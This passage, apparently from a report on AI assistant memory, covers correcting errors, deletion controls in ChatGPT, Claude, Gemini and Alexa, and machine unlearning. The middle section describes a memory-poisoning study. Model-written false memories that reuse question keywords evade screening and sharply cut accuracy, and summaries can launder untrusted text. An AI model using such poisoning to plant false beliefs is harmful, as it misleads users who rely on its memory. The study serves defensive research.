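Some of the agent's instructions could make that damage harder to repair. They forbid it to contradict, weaken or add exceptions to a rule marked as verified, except in one kind of merger between rules for very similar situations. If the agent's experience conflicts with a verified rule, it has to save a separate note about the conflict. This protects a correct rule when the agent has misunderstood what happened, but it also preserves the error if the original correction was wrong.

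Spark also treats a new note that restates an old one as evidence for the old one. That makes sense if two agents discovered the same thing independently. But if the second agent got the idea from the first one's note, an error in that note gains support without new evidence.

Replacing the model wouldn't remove the error either. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral notes that Claude had written, Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9%, and Claude's rose to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. False notes would presumably affect a new model too.

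### Why screening missed every false memory

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how much a few false memories reduce an assistant's accuracy. The tests used Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company makes, and LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about facts in long chat histories. With accurate memories, the assistant answered 85% of 120 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 30% when Karunanidhi added three false memories per question, 360 in all, which made up 1.2% of the stored material.

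One of the false memories was a short exchange in which the assistant told the user that they had 15 Spotify playlists, when they had 20. A language model had written the false memories in a single pass, reusing the key words of the questions, so they matched the questions more closely than the genuine memories did. The assistant read 15 memories before each answer, and on average three of them were false. A false one ranked first for every question.

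Aegis screens each memory before storing it. Its four stages check the format, look for passwords and personal data, apply fixed rules against malicious instructions, and in some cases have a language model judge the memory. In a separate test, the full system caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in other content and 74% of direct ones. It refused none of the 360 false memories.

This screening rarely interfered with harmless text. With all four stages, it wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words and 0.1% of ordinary instructions. Two established detectors flagged 42.8% of the same suspicious-sounding sentences. While loading the genuine chat histories, Aegis rejected 109 of 124,462 exchanges because they seemed to contain passwords. None of the rejected exchanges contained an answer to a benchmark question.

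Karunanidhi argues that a better scanner would not solve the problem, because nothing in the text of a plain false statement shows that it is false. A system could detect that "15 playlists" contradicts an older memory of 20, but it would still need to check the user's Spotify account to find out whether one number was wrong or the user had deleted five playlists.

### What ranking by source costs

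Since the false memories got into storage, the remaining defence was to make the assistant less likely to retrieve them. Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranks each memory by

score = a · similarity + b · trust

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and trust depends on where it came from. What the user says in conversation has a trust of 0.7, while web pages, the output of tools and notes from other agents have a trust of 0. Karunanidhi stored the false memories with a trust of 0, as if they had come from such a source.

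By default, a is 0.60 and b is 0.15. An untrusted memory then outranks one from the user if its similarity is higher by more than

0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then changed a to 0.45 and b to 0.35, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544. The table shows the percentage of questions the assistant answered correctly.

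| What the memory contained | No ranking by source | Default setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, the only untrusted ones | 30.0 | 31.7 | 47.5 |
| False memories and many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7 | not tested | 70.0 |
| No false memories, but the answers came from untrusted sources | 85.8 | not tested | 4.2 |

The 70% looks better than it should because the harmless untrusted memories never contained the answers. Removing them lost no useful information and gave the assistant less irrelevant text to read. In the last row, untrusted sources do contain the answers. Under the stronger setting, a memory from the user with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.47, while an untrusted memory can't score more than 0.45 even if it matches perfectly. The assistant retrieved none of the untrusted memories that held the answers.

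The assistant did say that it didn't know in 96% of those cases, which is usually better than a false answer. The test was also an extreme case. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the necessary evidence came from untrusted sources, the assistant would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

Even a perfectly accurate source label doesn't show whether a memory is true. It records how the information arrived, and users are often wrong about things that a website gets right. Take again the user who wrongly insists that the 9:15 train leaves at 9:50, and suppose that the railway's website gives the right time. The user's remark has a similarity of 0.6 to the next question about the train, and the website's entry has 0.9. The scores are

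- default setting: 0.465 for the user's remark and 0.54 for the website
- stronger setting: 0.515 for the user's remark and 0.405 for the website

The setting that protects better against attackers also makes the assistant follow the user's own mistake. This matters for assistants that learn from feedback because most of their errors come from the user, whom they are supposed to trust.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering that text's scores, but has not built this. The limit would have to be strict, because a 20% limit would have let through all three false memories among the 15 the assistant reads. A limit of one memory would reduce the harm, but the assistant would still have to decide whether that memory was true.

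### What the four assistants let users delete

By late 2026, users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Alexa could delete at least part of what the assistant had stored about them. The companies describe these controls in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's help page, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and several Amazon pages, including *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Some of the controls depend on the user's plan or region.

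| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Summary that may omit details | List of all remembered topics | Summary | Recordings, transcripts and typed requests |
| Correct | Edit the summary or tell ChatGPT | Edit a topic or tell Claude | Edit the summary | Tell Alexa |
| Delete one item | Delete the memory and the chat it came from | Delete the topic | Delete it from the summary, or delete the chat | Delete the request |
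| Delete everything | Delete and turn off memory, then delete chats | Reset memory, then delete chats | Delete the summary and all activity | Delete the whole voice history |
| Switch off | Yes | Yes, by pausing or resetting | Yes | Can stop saving recordings |
| Opt out of training | In the data controls | In the privacy settings, separate from memory | Turn off "Keep activity" | Setting for the use of recordings |
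| What can remain | Chats, files and connected apps; logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days | Chats after a memory reset; memories after deleting a chat | Chats that people have reviewed, for up to three years | Transcripts, until inactive for 30 days, after choosing not to save recordings |

Deleting a chat in ChatGPT may not delete a memory saved from it, and the chat remains if the user deletes only the memory. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats, including the one that caused the error. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something. To remove a false claim completely, users may have to search their memories, current and archived chats, files and connected apps.

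Claude's memory is easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes it as a list of short files that users can read and edit. A full reset permanently deletes all of these files, including the separate memories for each project. But it leaves the chats, and on paid plans Claude can search those unless the user also turns off that search. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it, though it did in the previous version, which some business customers still had. A user who relied on the old behaviour could easily leave an error in place.

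Gemini users can also edit or delete single items they have asked it to remember, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. If "Keep activity" is off, Google doesn't train its models on new chats. But if the user then submits feedback, such as a report of a wrong answer, Google collects it along with the last 24 hours of chats, may use all of this to improve its models, and keeps what its reviewers have read for up to three years.

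Alexa's controls mostly concern recordings and transcripts. Users can delete them by date range, device or profile, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. The older Alexa can delete its voice history when asked, but Alexa+ can't, and *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* warns that deleting recordings could make Alexa work less well. Amazon also has people review a very small sample of requests for training, and *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* says users can manage how Amazon uses their recordings for this purpose.

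None of these resets changes shared weights that a company has already trained. Opting out keeps later conversations out of training, with exceptions like Google's, but it doesn't undo what a model has learned from earlier ones.

### One false memory and five summaries

Suppose an assistant had 200 correct notes about the user with the allergic sister before it recorded the wrong allergy. Over the next month, it adds 34 correct notes and five summaries that repeat the error, for things such as a packing list and a dentist's appointment. It now has 240 notes, six of which contain the error.

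The user finds the original note and deletes it, which leaves five copies. If each note with the error has a 30% chance of coming up when the user asks a medical question, and these chances are independent, the probability that the assistant sees the error at least once was

1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%

before the deletion, and is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

afterwards. The deletion has achieved very little, and the assistant may soon write the original note again on the strength of the five summaries.

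The user has several other options. The table assumes that they know when the error began.

| Action | Notes with the error that remain | Correct notes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the original note | 5 | 0 |
| Delete the original note and all five summaries | 0 | 0, but the summaries' other contents are lost |
| Restore the memory from the day before the error | 0 | 34 |
| Wipe everything | 0 | 234 |

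Deleting all six notes is best if the user can find them. That may be difficult, because a summary might mention a medical card without using the word "penicillin", and ChatGPT's overview doesn't show everything it remembers. Restoring an earlier version doesn't require finding the notes, but it removes more correct notes the longer the error goes unnoticed. If the assistant added 34 correct notes a month and the error went unnoticed for six months, the user would lose 204 correct notes. Wiping everything makes sense if the user has no idea when the error began, or if the memory contains many errors.

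Few users can restore an assistant's memory to a chosen date. Some versions of ChatGPT keep a version history of saved memories. Claude users can export their memory as a backup and import it again, though Anthropic calls this feature experimental. A user could export a copy every month and, after a reset, import the last accurate one. With either assistant, the error may return unless the user also deletes the chat in which the misunderstanding began.

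A developer could make such repairs much easier by recording which notes and chats each summary came from. Deleting the original note would then prompt the assistant to rewrite the five summaries without it. Claude's previous version did something similar for chats, since deleting one also removed its contents from the overall summary. Recording sources would also help against attackers. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that an attacker can make untrusted information look trustworthy by getting the agent to summarise it, because the summary then seems to come from the agent itself.

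### Whether people use controls, and whether they work

The two lines that reversed a chatbot's advice about methamphetamine suggest that deleting a note can have a large effect when no copies remain. But the help pages for ChatGPT and Claude don't report how many people ever open their memory settings, or how often an error returns after someone deletes it.

Researchers have studied similar controls on YouTube for longer. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study by Ricks and McCrosky, used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. For some volunteers, clicking the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, while for a control group it sent nothing. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented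 43% of these recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints. This is a fair point about the design, but many people who click "Not interested" probably expect it to reduce similar videos by more than 11%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" worked better than the other methods they tried. It removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page but had little effect on those beside a video. The automated accounts used the button persistently and had no other interests, whereas Mozilla's volunteers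 clicked when they felt like it and kept watching whatever they liked. The button can therefore be effective, but it may not achieve much in ordinary use.

In a survey of 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, Liu, Wu and Resnick also found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. An assistant's memory settings are less visible than a button next to a video, so even fewer people may know about them. People also have to notice an error before they look for a way to delete it.

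### Removing one person's lessons from shared weights

A developer that trains on users' feedback can delete a person's ratings from its files in seconds, but removing the ratings' effect on the model is much harder because every later update started from weights those ratings had already changed.

Subtracting the change a user made to a model's weights may not remove that user's influence. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each user's feedback moves it halfway towards the value they prefer. Ana prefers 10, so it moves to 5. Ben prefers 4, so it moves from 5 to 4.5. If Ana asks the developer to remove her influence, subtracting the 5 points she added gives −0.5. But if Ana had never used the assistant, Ben's feedback would have moved the weight from 0 to 2. The only sure way to remove her influence is to retrain from the start without her feedback, but a language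 model has billions of weights and may have learned from millions of people.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a way to retrain with less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model trained on that data. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from much less data, and running 20 large language models for every request would take a lot of computation. The method would suit small add-ons better, such as adapters trained for one user, which the developer can delete.

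Most research on language models instead tries to remove information from a finished model through a little extra training. This is often called approximate unlearning, and it can stop a model from repeating a fact without removing the fact from its weights. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After several methods had apparently removed a set of facts, they retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. For information from the model's original training, the retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

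Even compressing a model can bring back information it was meant to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability, and found that the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored each weight with four bits, as developers often do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it.

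Newer methods can be more thorough. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a fresh or partly scrambled model to imitate one that had gone through unlearning. The new model copied the behaviour without most of the hidden knowledge. In their tests, the removal was about as hard to reverse as with full retraining on filtered data, and the method needed 60–80% as much computing. That may be worthwhile for removing dangerous knowledge, but companies are unlikely to do it for each user's reset.

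These studies also tried to remove facts, which are easier to test for than the effects of one person's ratings. Researchers can ask about a fact to see whether the model can still produce it, but a few hundred thumbs-ups may have made the model slightly more agreeable in every conversation. To check that this influence was gone, the developer would need to train a comparison model without the ratings, and unlearning is supposed to avoid that kind of retraining.

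If a developer trains each new version from the previous one, leaving the ratings out of later training data doesn't remove their influence either. That influence carries over in the weights and may fade only as other feedback contradicts it. Rolling back to a version from before the ratings would remove it, but would also remove what the model has since learned from everyone else.
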